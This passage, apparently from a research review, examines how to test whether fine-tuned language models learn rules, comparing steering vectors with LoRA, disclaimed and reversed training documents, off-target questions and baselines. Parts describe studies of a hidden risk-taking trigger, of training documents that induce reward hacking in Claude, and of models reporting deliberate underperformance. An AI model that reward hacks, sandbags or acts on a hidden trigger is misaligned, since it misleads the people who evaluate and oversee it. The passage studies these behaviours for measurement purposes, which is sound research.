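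Wang and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and four tasks from earlier studies. The training texts gave examples without stating the rule behind them, the reverse of the Pangolin experiments.

| Task | Training examples | Test | Where the vector goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices between two options, always the risky one or always the safe one | Describe its own attitude to risk | The last token before the answer |
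| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | Describe the function in words or code | The function's name |
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities | Name the city and answer questions about it | The city's codename |
| Risk with a trigger | Risky choices if a trigger is in the prompt, safe ones otherwise | Say whether it has such a trigger | The last token before the answer |

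The researchers first applied LoRA to a single layer and examined what it had learned to add. For the three tasks without a trigger, they recorded the added vector at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of a French and Spanish fleet. They then compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Almost every pair scored close to 1 or −1, so LoRA was pushing the model along nearly the same line in both texts.

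This doesn't quite establish a constant push, because LoRA could still push hard at some tokens and weakly or backwards at others, and those differences could encode a condition. So Wang and colleagues averaged the additions into one vector and added only that vector. On the functions task this worked in the early layers, though less reliably than LoRA. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks that had no trigger.

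The evidence is clearest for risk. An earlier account of the same work, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, describes 288 training and validation questions. In one, the model chooses between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and another that will get either 1,000 or none. With LoRA on all layers, the model made the trained choice on about 97% of held-out questions, and a steering vector at layer 22 outperformed LoRA at that layer. The words closest to the averaged safety vector included "cautious" and "reduction", and the most distant included "thrilling".

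The same report includes an off-target test, which uses questions that the rule doesn't cover. The researchers rewrote ten questions about the model's own attitude to risk to remove the word "you", and the effect of training hardly changed. Much of what looks like a model describing itself may therefore be a general tilt toward risky or cautious answers, although ten questions is a small sample.

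Functions and locations are important exceptions, because the researchers added the trained vector only where the codename appeared. A prompt that doesn't mention City 12345 is therefore unaffected. The researchers had built in the condition "when this city comes up" themselves. Asking a LoRA-trained model about City 67890, which it has never seen, would be informative. If it also calls that city Tokyo, it hasn't tied Tokyo to the codename.

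Models trained with LoRA on all layers showed almost no ability to describe the function or identify the city, probably because they overfitted the training examples, so single-layer LoRA is the fairer comparison. For Tokyo, even single-layer LoRA worked only in a narrow band of middle layers.

### A constant push with a conditional result

In the trigger task, the steering vector reached nearly 100% on new questions of the same kind, even though the researchers added the same vector whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. This is surprising because the right choice depends on the trigger. A model that ignored it would get about half the choices right if prompts with and without it were equally common.

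The likely explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Each token has a key, *k*, and the current token has a query, which the model computes by multiplying its state by a matrix *Q*. The better the query matches a key, the more the model reads from that token. In simplified form, adding *v* to the state changes the match to:

(*Q*(*h* + *v*)) · *k* = *Qh* · *k* + *Qv* · *k*

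The vector *v* is constant, but the last term also depends on *k*, which varies with the prompt. If *Qv* happens to match the trigger's key, the model attends more to the trigger, but only when the prompt contains it. Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the original model's queries at the last token. The trigger stopped working when they did this in every layer, though they call the evidence preliminary.

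The actual test was to report the trigger, and the trained models did this less accurately than the original model, whether they were trained with LoRA or a steering vector. Since LoRA failed too, the result doesn't show that a steering vector can't teach this kind of self-report, because Gemma 3 12B may not be capable of it.

The trigger task shows that adding the same vector inside the network doesn't necessarily change every answer in the same way. Finding a steering vector therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the rule's condition. Determining whether it does requires testing the model on both questions that meet the condition and questions that don't.

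### Using a rule or replacing it

There is a good case that a model that has become cautious uses the rule "always choose the safe option". The rule has no exceptions, so following it requires only a push toward caution at every choice. The vector doesn't contain the answers, so to pick the meme with 100 certain likes, the model still has to work out which option is safe, and it does this for scenarios it hasn't seen before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of the concept, which many of its later computations use, and that training produced a way to activate it. This is arguably similar to what a person does when they resolve to be careful and then act carefully.

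One problem with a uniform push is that it can also change answers the rule doesn't cover. A model that has become more cautious everywhere might hedge when a user asks for a bold advertising slogan, even though a rule about choosing between options doesn't call for that. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes among its hypotheses that a direction may be entangled with other features, so that adding it changes them too, and that one fixed vector is too crude an approximation of the change that many individual prompts need. If the rule has an exception, such as "choose the safe option unless the user has asked for a gamble", a uniform push also gives the wrong answer whenever the exception applies.

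A model that has learned the rule and a model whose answers have all shifted respond the same way to every question inside the rule's scope, but differently outside it. A high application score therefore shows that a model gives the right outputs, but showing that it uses the rule also requires evidence that the behavior stops outside that scope.

### Documents that say they are false

Wang and colleagues trained on examples, but training on documents that assert a claim also leaves a constant trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in internal state at each of the first five tokens. The averages reflected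 the fine-tuning material even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added this average difference to a model trained on false claims about cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

Removing the constant difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly prevented this difference, though some models then learned the intended material less well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds steering vectors from the same kind of average and reports that they can make a model misbehave well outside the narrow training area.

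The experiment with Pangolin's reward for German did not settle whether the model had learned a claim or only associated the words in it. Negated training texts can help show which. A model that only associates Pangolin with German will shift toward German even after training on texts that say Pangolin never answers in German.

Slocum and colleagues ran a version of this test with their invented facts. They put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a second version, the notice also listed which parts were false, and in a third it called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened belief in the egregious facts but made little or no difference to belief in the more plausible ones, which the models kept asserting.

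When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and identified the text as false. Although the models could understand the disclaimers, training on the documents still affected them.

This is limited evidence about negation, because the model was also trained to predict the several hundred words after the notice, which treated 450°F as the right temperature for a cake. A stricter test would use documents that say throughout that cakes do not bake at 450°F.

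The researchers did succeed when they trained the model on chats in which a system prompt gave the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. After this training, the model no longer treated the false facts as true when the prompt was absent. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents helped less.

The form of the denial may also matter. After reading a paper called *Negation Neglect*, the LessWrong user gabeorosan ran some informal fine-tuning experiments. A plain "The document below is false" had little effect, but attributing the text to a known fiction writer, or adding a credible expert who disputed it, reduced belief significantly. gabeorosan guesses that models respond better to framings that appeared in their original training.

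An older experiment fits that guess. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and marked each definition of an alias with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and definitions with the second contradicted them. The model then absorbed new definitions more readily if they carried the first string, because that string had been a useful sign of reliability. Even so, it absorbed the contradicted definitions to some extent, which the researchers attributed to the alias and the name appearing side by side.

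### The same vocabulary with the opposite rule

A bare denial, such as "Pangolin does not answer in German", is hard to test. Models rarely reply in German to an English question, so a model that fully understood the denial would look the same as one that had learned nothing. With a reversed rule, such as "Pangolin answers in French and never in German", the experimenter can observe whether the model answers in French.

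Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, built two large document sets on this principle. Claude is described in one as always exploiting flaws in its grading when it can, and in the other as never doing so. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length without demonstrating it, and they use the relevant keywords with similar frequency.

With two such sets, we can make a rough estimate of how much of the change comes from the shared subject matter and how much from the claim. Let *P* be the change in a behavior after training on the "always" documents and *N* the change after the "never" documents. If the subject matter shifts the behavior by *s* in both cases, and the claim shifts it by *c* in opposite directions, then *P* = *s* + *c* and *N* = *s* − *c*. Therefore:

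*s* = (*P* + *N*) / 2 and *c* = (*P* − *N*) / 2

The table applies this to the two most capable models in the study. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| | Before | "Always" | "Never" | Subject matter (*s*) | Claim (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 4.25 | 2.55 |
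| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 2.30 | 2.10 |

The two sets of documents moved reward hacking in opposite directions, and the claim made more difference than the subject matter. This is good evidence that the models learned something from what the documents stated. But in the XL model, reasoning about how to maximize reward became more common after training on either set, including the one that says Claude never reward hacks. An experimenter who had trained only on the "always" documents would have attributed the whole 6.8-point rise to the claim.

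These estimates assume that the two claims have equal and opposite effects, which is doubtful here. Haiku's reasoning rate started at 0.1% and could hardly fall, so the formula probably overstates *s* in the last row. The "always" set was also larger and included extra claims linking reward-seeking to hacking. The two sets shared ideas as well as vocabulary. Hu and colleagues point out that some "never" documents describe following the user's wishes as the best way to maximize reward, so a model could learn to think about reward from that claim rather than from the shared words.

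*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared more closely matched texts. It used Facebook posts containing the false claim that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each, and asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. Most of the increase therefore came from the false claim, and training on text about arson had little effect by itself. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the three runs on the false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers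 out of 12.

### Questions where the rule should change nothing

Reversing the training texts requires a second round of fine-tuning. Off-target questions take less work, since the experimenter only has to ask the trained model about more cases. For Marmot's rule, the experimenter can raise the stake, which tests the other branch of the rule, or keep the stake small and ask about a different chatbot, Otter, which the training texts never mention.

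Four imaginary models each gamble half the time on every kind of question before training. The figures below show how often they gamble afterwards.

| | Marmot, small stake | Marmot, large stake | Otter, small stake | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | High | Low | 50%, as before | |
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | To take risks |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 50% | That Marmot takes risks |
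| Model C | 90% | 10% | 90% | When to gamble, but not who does |
| Model D | 90% | 10% | 50% | Marmot's rule |

The usual application test covers only the first column, where all four models score 90%. When both of Marmot's branches count equally, models A and B fall to 50%, the same as before training, while C and D stay at 90%. C and D differ only in the Otter column. If the experimenter also trained a copy of each model on the reversed rule, in which Marmot gambles only on large stakes, the copy of A would still gamble on everything and the copy of D would swap its first two scores.

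In their other experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and asked whether a country's capital was in a group of four cities. If the group contains just one of Paris and Berlin, the answer depends on which is the capital, so the question is on-target. If it contains both or neither, the answer is the same either way, so the question is off-target. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 68.7% on the on-target questions after training on true capitals and 54.7% after training on false ones. On the off-target questions, it scored 73.1% and 76.2%. Accuracy was lower only on the questions that the false fact should affect, so a general loss of ability can't explain the difference.

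Scores on tests unrelated to the training also need a control model. Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on false capitals, and 4.08 points after training on true ones. Nearly all of the loss after training on false capitals therefore came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

An off-target change can also result from something the experimenter taught. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) first trains a model in a way meant to link two behaviors, then fine-tunes it to show one of them, such as naming the owl as its favorite animal. Both behaviors then increase. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning increases only the behavior it targets, and the first stage alone leaves both near zero. Both comparisons are necessary because the combined result alone would look like ordinary spillover.

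Percentages can make a uniform shift look like a learned rule. Suppose training multiplies the odds of gambling by nine on every question. A model that gambled on 50% of small stakes will now gamble on 90%, because the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1. If it gambled on only 1% of large stakes, the odds go from 1:99 to 9:99, or about 8%. Gambling has risen by 40 points on small stakes, where it follows the rule, and by only 7 on large stakes, where it doesn't. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose on-target and off-target questions with similar scores before training, or compare the factor by which the odds changed.

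## Rules learned from examples: use without statement

Some experiments reverse the Pangolin design. Researchers show a model only examples that fit a rule, either in training or in the prompt, and then ask it to state the rule. This can produce "applies only" results, in which the model follows the rule but can't state it.

### Functions learned one pair at a time

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing by 2). Each function had a random six-letter name. A typical training example was a few lines of Python code that printed one function's output for one input. For a function that divides by 3 and rounds down, an input of 19 would print 6. No example contained a definition. They then asked the model to define the functions and to use them in new ways, and the model had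 to answer without writing out its reasoning.

| Question | Type | Average probability of a correct answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition in code | Restating | 43% | 3% |
| Choose its description from five options | Restating | 74% | 20% |
| Give an input that produces a certain output | Application | 60% | 11% |
| Apply one function to the output of another | Application | 23% | 8% |

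For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues got their baseline by asking the trained model about the wrong function, because an untrained model often refuses to answer such questions. For x + 14, they measured how often the model wrote "x + 14" when the prompt named one of the other functions. If training had only made the model more likely to write "x + 14" regardless of the function named, the score and the baseline would be about equal. The large difference shows that the model linked each definition to a name, though Wang and colleagues later found that adding a constant vector to the model's activations at the name can be enough to produce this.

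Finding an input for a given output is better evidence that the model learned the rule than printing a function's output, which is the task it practiced. The model could have printed outputs from a memorized table, since the inputs ran from −99 to 98 and it saw each input-output pair about 13 times. Finding inputs is harder to do from memory, because the training examples never ran in that direction and models often fail to recall facts in reverse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded by using what it already knew about inverting simple functions.

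The composition score is the least convincing. The researchers had trained the model to compose eight other functions, because the task was too hard without practice. The size of the gain is also unclear, since the scores in the table differ by 15 points but the main text gives a gain of 6.

The researchers also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been fine-tuned on them. On the function task, this model beat its baselines and did better than the fine-tuned model on some questions, including composition, but it did worse overall. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. On three of the paper's other tasks, examples in the prompt essentially didn't help. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably learned the rules during training, not by recalling examples when they answered.

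The comparison was uneven, since about 5,000 of the fine-tuning examples were relevant to any one question about a function, and the researchers did no special work to improve the prompts. They also didn't let the models reason in writing, which would let a model find x + 14 by subtracting a function's input from its output. The results describe older models and may not apply to newer ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the researchers gave to both, but they didn't train GPT-4 on functions because of the cost.

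### When the question is the problem

The two restating scores for the same functions, 74% and 43%, differ by 31 points, and guessing explains only part of the difference. With the correction for guessing described earlier, 74% on five-choice questions means the model knew about 68% of the answers, still far above 43%.

The multiple-choice question also requires less knowledge. The models showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, and often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could tell the function added a small number, but not which one. That would be enough to answer most of the multiple-choice questions, because only one of the other 18 functions, x + 14, simply adds a number, and it would appear among four randomly chosen wrong options about 22% of the time.

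Some wrong answers had little to do with the function. When the function was randomly named "pyalvt", for example, the model sometimes replied with the text that Python displays for a function object. The researchers suspect that names starting with "py" led it to misread the task. An experimenter who used only that name and that question could conclude that the model had learned nothing.

It can also be unclear which statement counts as correct. In another task, models trained on individual flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time then predicted heads with a probability above 90%. If such a model says that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, its answer fits its own predictions but not the training data. When the researchers rescored the models' free-form answers against the learned probabilities, GPT-3.5's score fell and GPT-4's rose.

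*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) found a much clearer "applies only" result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to label strings of five words as true or false according to simple rules, such as whether the string contains "lizard". For ten rules, the model labeled more than 90% of new strings correctly, even when the strings had been altered to mislead it. When asked to state the rule in its own words, it failed all 200 times. When given two options to choose from, it beat chance on about half of the rules. After being trained to explain other rules, it gave any correct explanations in its own words for only three of the ten.

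With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 stated 72% of the rules in its own words and chose the right description every time, while GPT-3 stated 7% and chose the right description 45% of the time. The tests used only the three kinds of rule that each model classified best, so the rules may have differed between the two models.

A model may also contain information about its behavior that it doesn't report when asked. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known habits, such as adding errors when a user asks for a spelling correction. They then trained a single set of LoRA weights that made each copy describe its own habit. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on copies left out of this training. With the added weights, the copies described their habits correctly 37.7% of the time at the smallest size and 77.3% at the largest. Without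 these weights, the rate was below 10% at every size.

So fine-tuning had left usable information about the habits in these models. But this doesn't show that the models could have described their habits unaided, because the ability to put that information into words may come from the added weights. The added weights can also cause false reports. In one test, models with other hidden habits described deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of their responses when the weights were added.

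### Models that call themselves risky

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on choices that showed a consistent tendency, such as always taking the risky option. The models could then report the tendency, for example by describing themselves as risky. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models can't have copied this description from the training data, which never stated the tendency. It suggests that a model may have some access to its own tendencies, or that training it to take risks may also have taught it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

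A model with a general bias toward the word "risky" would give the same answer. The earlier test that removed "you" from questions about risk favors this explanation, at least for Gemma 3 12B. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a single steering vector can reproduce the full effect, but that the vectors are specific to a subject area.

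Plunkett and colleagues used a rule too detailed to be explained by a preference for one word. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for an apartment, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing it the weights. They then asked it, in separate prompts, to choose as Macbeth and to say how heavily it was weighing each feature.

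The researchers compared the reported weights with the weights that best explained the model's own choices, which avoids the problem with the coin. The correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.10 for a GPT-4o that hadn't seen the choices, so common sense about apartments explains little of the result. Training the model to report the weights of half the decision-makers raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74.

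A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, but a uniform shift toward one kind of answer could not produce it across 500 random weights. The correlation is good evidence that a model can partly state a rule it learned only from examples. It is less clear whether this is self-description, since the model was answering as Macbeth, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the model introspects.

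In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-description more directly. They measured how 12 model setups behaved in nine evaluations, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They also asked each model to predict its own rates and those of capable AI agents in general.

| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
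|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking about the model itself gave no advantage in predicting its behavior. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better, with a correlation of 0.35. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge over smaller models. The one consistent effect of the word "you" was that models reported less harmful behavior.

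These results don't contradict the risk experiment, because Blandfort and Pawar studied behavior from the models' ordinary training rather than one tendency researchers had just taught. But they show why a correct self-description needs this control. If a model trained to take risks also describes AI agents in general as risky, its answer about itself is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Success by copying in a text game

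Application scores can also mislead, for example when a model copies an answer. *Hero's Journey*, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), separately scores whether a model can state a rule and whether it succeeds in a text game. The model reads accounts of earlier adventurers, then must defeat a new guardian. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as prophet. In half of the eight tasks, a hidden rule links these traits to the weapon that defeats the guardian. In the other half, the rule determines extra steps, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

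For the statement score, the model describes the rule and another model grades the description. The game score depends on how many attempts the model needs:

game score = success rate × (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of attempts that would guarantee success by trying everything, and *t* is the number the model used. If *n* is 5, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.375 and on the third 0.17. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which is an arithmetic error.)

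A player who ignores the rule and tries the options in random order will sometimes succeed early. If every value of *t* from 1 to *n* is equally likely, the average score is:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The table compares this trial-and-error score with four of the published results. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Rule and model | Statement score | Game score | Trial and error | Right answer appears in the accounts? |
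|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role sets its color (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.23 | No |
| Class sets the weapon's size, except for one role (Gemini 3.1 Flash) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Class decides whether role sets size or color (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Class sets the extra step, role sets when to do it (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.36 | No |

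The first row is the best evidence that a model used the rule. The correct combination of size and color never appears in the accounts, so the model couldn't have copied it, and the model scored far above trial and error. In the last row, GPT-OSS-120B could partly state the rule but almost never used it successfully. Gemini may have picked a weapon it had read about, so its result is not clear evidence of use without statement.

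Zheng and colleagues estimate how often a model could succeed by copying. Their baseline, which they call contextual bias, is the success rate of a player who picks at random from the different answers in the accounts. If the accounts mention two weapons and one is right, this player succeeds half the time, but with six weapons the rate falls to one in six. More accounts can therefore give more evidence about the rule while making copying less successful.

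To separate the two explanations, the researchers varied the number of rule-following accounts they gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, from none to twice as many as needed to determine the rule. On most tasks, scores rose until the accounts were sufficient and then leveled off, as expected if the models inferred the rule. When class determined whether role set size or color, scores peaked while the accounts were still insufficient and then fell, following the copying baseline rather than the amount of evidence for the rule.

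Seven human participants beat the best model by an average of 13 points on the game and 30 points on stating the rule, though each tried only one version of each task. The researchers limited most of the models, including GPT-5.4-mini, to 512 tokens per response, which leaves little room for reasoning, and they didn't test the strongest models of 2026.

### Test inputs that separate rival rules

Even a model that doesn't copy may have learned a different rule that fits the same examples. For example, a model trained only on positive inputs to divide by 3 and drop the remainder could have learned either to round down or to round toward zero.

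| Input | Round down | Round toward zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 98 | 32 | 32 |
| −33 | −11 | −11 |
| −32 | −11 | −10 |

An input of −32 separates these rules, but no positive input can, and neither can −33, because it divides evenly by 3. The rules are easy to confuse. *Connecting the Dots* gives −10 as the output for −32 in an illustration, although the Python definition used in the experiment gives −11. The training data included negative inputs, so it did separate the rules.

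Sherburn and colleagues included such inputs in their test. If all the training strings are in lower case, only a string in capitals can show whether a model that checks for "dog" also accepts "DOG". They used 15 kinds of alteration, but acknowledge that no such list rules out every alternative rule. A model could also be checking for "lizard" or a made-up word that never appears in the test.

A rival rule can also be much broader than the intended one. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it came from the 19th century. A question about transport might reveal the broader rule, but more questions about birds could not.

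The experimenter can also use the input that separates two rules to check the model's statement. Suppose one model defines its function as rounding toward zero and gives −10 for −32. It has learned the wrong rule but describes its own behavior correctly. Another model writes the same definition but gives −11, so its statement doesn't match what it does. If the experimenter tested only positive inputs, both models would get full marks for stating and applying the rule.

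## How the choice of baseline changes the result

An application score is easier to interpret when the test inputs separate rival rules, but it still has to be compared with a baseline. For example, an experimenter trains a model on the description of Marmot, the invented chatbot that gambles when the stake is small and plays safe when it is large. The experimenter then asks the model whether Marmot would gamble in various situations, half of them with small stakes, and it gets 70% right. Whether the rule had a large or modest effect depends on the baseline.

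### Five baselines for one score

| Baseline | Score | Trained model's lead | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 20 points | The model is guessing |
| Untrained model | 50% | 20 points | The model already answered this way |
| Control model, trained on the same texts without Marmot's rule | 62% | 8 points | Any similar training would have raised the score |
| Model trained on the reversed rule | 54% | 16 points | The vocabulary raised the score, whatever the texts claimed |
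| Untrained model with the rule in its prompt | 90% | −20 points | The task is too hard even with the rule in view |

Chance and the untrained model give the same baseline here, but they could differ. A model whose pretraining data included a lot about gambling might already predict that people risk small sums more readily, and so start at 60%.

Using the control model as the baseline changes the result most. Its training texts discussed chatbots and gambling but left out Marmot's rule, and it still gained 12 points, perhaps from general remarks about small bets. Only the remaining 8 points depend on the rule. Few controls give a result as clear as in the German-reward experiment, where the control model never found the bonus.

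The 16-point lead over the model with reversed training texts overstates the true rule's effect, because the reversed rule lowers that model's score. Halving the lead, as in the earlier formula for opposite sets of documents, again gives 8 points. But that formula assumes the two rules have equal and opposite effects, so the reversed model can't replace the control. If the control had also scored 70%, the true rule would have had no effect, and the whole 16-point lead would have come from the reversed rule lowering the score.

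The last baseline is a ceiling, which shows how well the model does when it doesn't have to recall the rule. If the ceiling is 90%, a trained model that scores 70% is 20 points short of what it could do, although it is 30 points short of a perfect score.

With a floor and a ceiling, we can calculate how much of the possible gain the training achieved:

share of possible gain = (trained − baseline) / (rule in prompt − baseline)

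- Against the untrained model: (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 20/40 = 50%
- Against the control model: (70 − 62) / (90 − 62) = 8/28 = 29%

Doubling to correct for chance, as the potemkin test does, would give 40%, because it assumes a ceiling of 100%. Burns and colleagues introduced the same calculation in 2023 to measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their formula, called "performance gap recovered".

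### How a baseline can hide transfer

A high starting score leaves little room for improvement. Suppose the test covers only large stakes, and the untrained model already plays safe 88% of the time. If the ceiling is 90%, complete transfer adds only 2 points, and a 2-point error in the trained model's score could change the share of the possible gain from 100% to zero. The experimenter needs a rule that the untrained model would often break.

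A control can also learn the rule from texts that no longer state it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model on a large set of related facts about animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. In real words, a training text might say that birds include eagles, and the test would ask whether eagles are a type of bird. The model did better than chance on such reversals. The researchers suggest that other sentences, such as one saying that eagles have wings, gave it another way to infer the answer.

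The same could happen with Marmot. If the experimenter deletes the rule but keeps the sentence "Marmot never worries about losing a dollar", the control model can still learn half of the rule from that sentence. A control that reached 68% this way would shrink the measured gain to 2 points. One check is to put the control texts in another model's prompt and ask it what Marmot does with small stakes. If that model answers correctly, the texts still reveal the rule.

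If the prompt supplies more than the rule, the ceiling can also be too high, which makes the share of the possible gain too small. For example, the prompt "Gamble on small stakes" gives the model an order, whereas the model would still have to apply the description "Marmot gambles on small stakes." A fair ceiling comes from a prompt that adds only the training description above the ordinary test question.

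Berglund and colleagues compared their chatbot results with performance on the same tasks when the prompt contained a direct instruction. For the chatbot Pangolin, the prompt included "Answer the question in German" but didn't mention Pangolin. It began with a fixed set of worked examples of other instructions, because the base models they used had no training in following instructions. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can do the task, but it sets a generous ceiling for transfer, since the model doesn't have to connect a chatbot with its description and the examples show it what an answer looks like.

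Scores were lower out of context than in context at every model size, and the gap widened from the second-largest GPT-3 model to the largest. The ratio between the two scores had no steady pattern, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement with size came from better general ability.

### The whole training set in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison more even. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of texts, then gave the original model the same texts in its prompt and asked both models the same questions. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, without listing the answer choices in the prompt.

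| Training texts | Test | Advantage of having the texts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, with the name before the description | Pick the name that fits a description, out of four | Very large: nearly perfect, against almost zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choose "less" or "more" for the reversed comparison | Smaller but noticeable |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Pick the conclusion that follows, out of six | Large, though fine-tuning beat chance |
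| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reversals, chained inferences, and questions about categories known from one fact | Moderate overall, minimal for categories known from one fact |

The result for celebrities shows why chance alone is a poor baseline. Guessing among four names earns 25%, and the original model scored about that. The fine-tuned model scored almost zero because it always preferred names that it had learned to produce after a description, and the correct names had only come first in their sentences. This bias might have hidden a weak link that the model had learned between a description and its name. Offering four names that had all come first in training would remove the problem.

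Having the texts in the prompt doesn't guarantee the best possible score. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the in-context score fell substantially. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests with the texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. For the largest sets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model. If the in-context score is used as the ceiling but is lower than the trained model's score, the share of the possible gain exceeds 100%. If it is lower than the baseline, the share has no sensible meaning.

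### News items with consequences

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) used 75 invented or surprising news items, 15 in each of five areas. Each item had five multiple-choice questions with four options. The mathematics items are rules. In one, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and one question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is. The answer is 28, and the wrong options include 7 and 12, the results of ordinary addition and multiplication.

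The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters scored well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning, which taught them to recite the news when a user asked about its topic. The two smallest models did badly even with the news in the prompt, so their failures after fine-tuning are weak evidence about transfer.

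Most items have a wrong answer that a model is likely to choose if it hasn't seen the news. This lowers starting scores and can push them below chance. A model that rises from 10% to 25% on such questions may have learned only to stop choosing that answer. Comparing its score with both chance and the untrained model's score would show this.

The gap after plain fine-tuning is more striking because the models could reason in writing, so a fine-tuned model could write out the definition of addiplication before applying it.

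For each training run, Park and colleagues reported the best of 11 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), including the one from before training. A method that made the model worse at every step would appear to have no effect. They found that plain fine-tuning almost always drove accuracy to zero by the end of training, which the best-checkpoint scores don't show. Choosing letters at random would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learned to recite news instead. They say using the final checkpoint would not change their other findings.

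In most runs, fine-tuning also lowered the ceiling, because models got worse at answering with the news in the prompt as they got better at answering without it. Longer training often reversed the loss. Suppose the control model for Marmot scores 80% with the rule in its prompt, compared with 90% for the untrained model. Using 80% as the ceiling raises the share of the possible gain from 29% to 44% (8/18), although the trained model is no better at using the rule. Experimenters should say which model set the ceiling, and ideally report both ceilings.

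### What made the gap shrink

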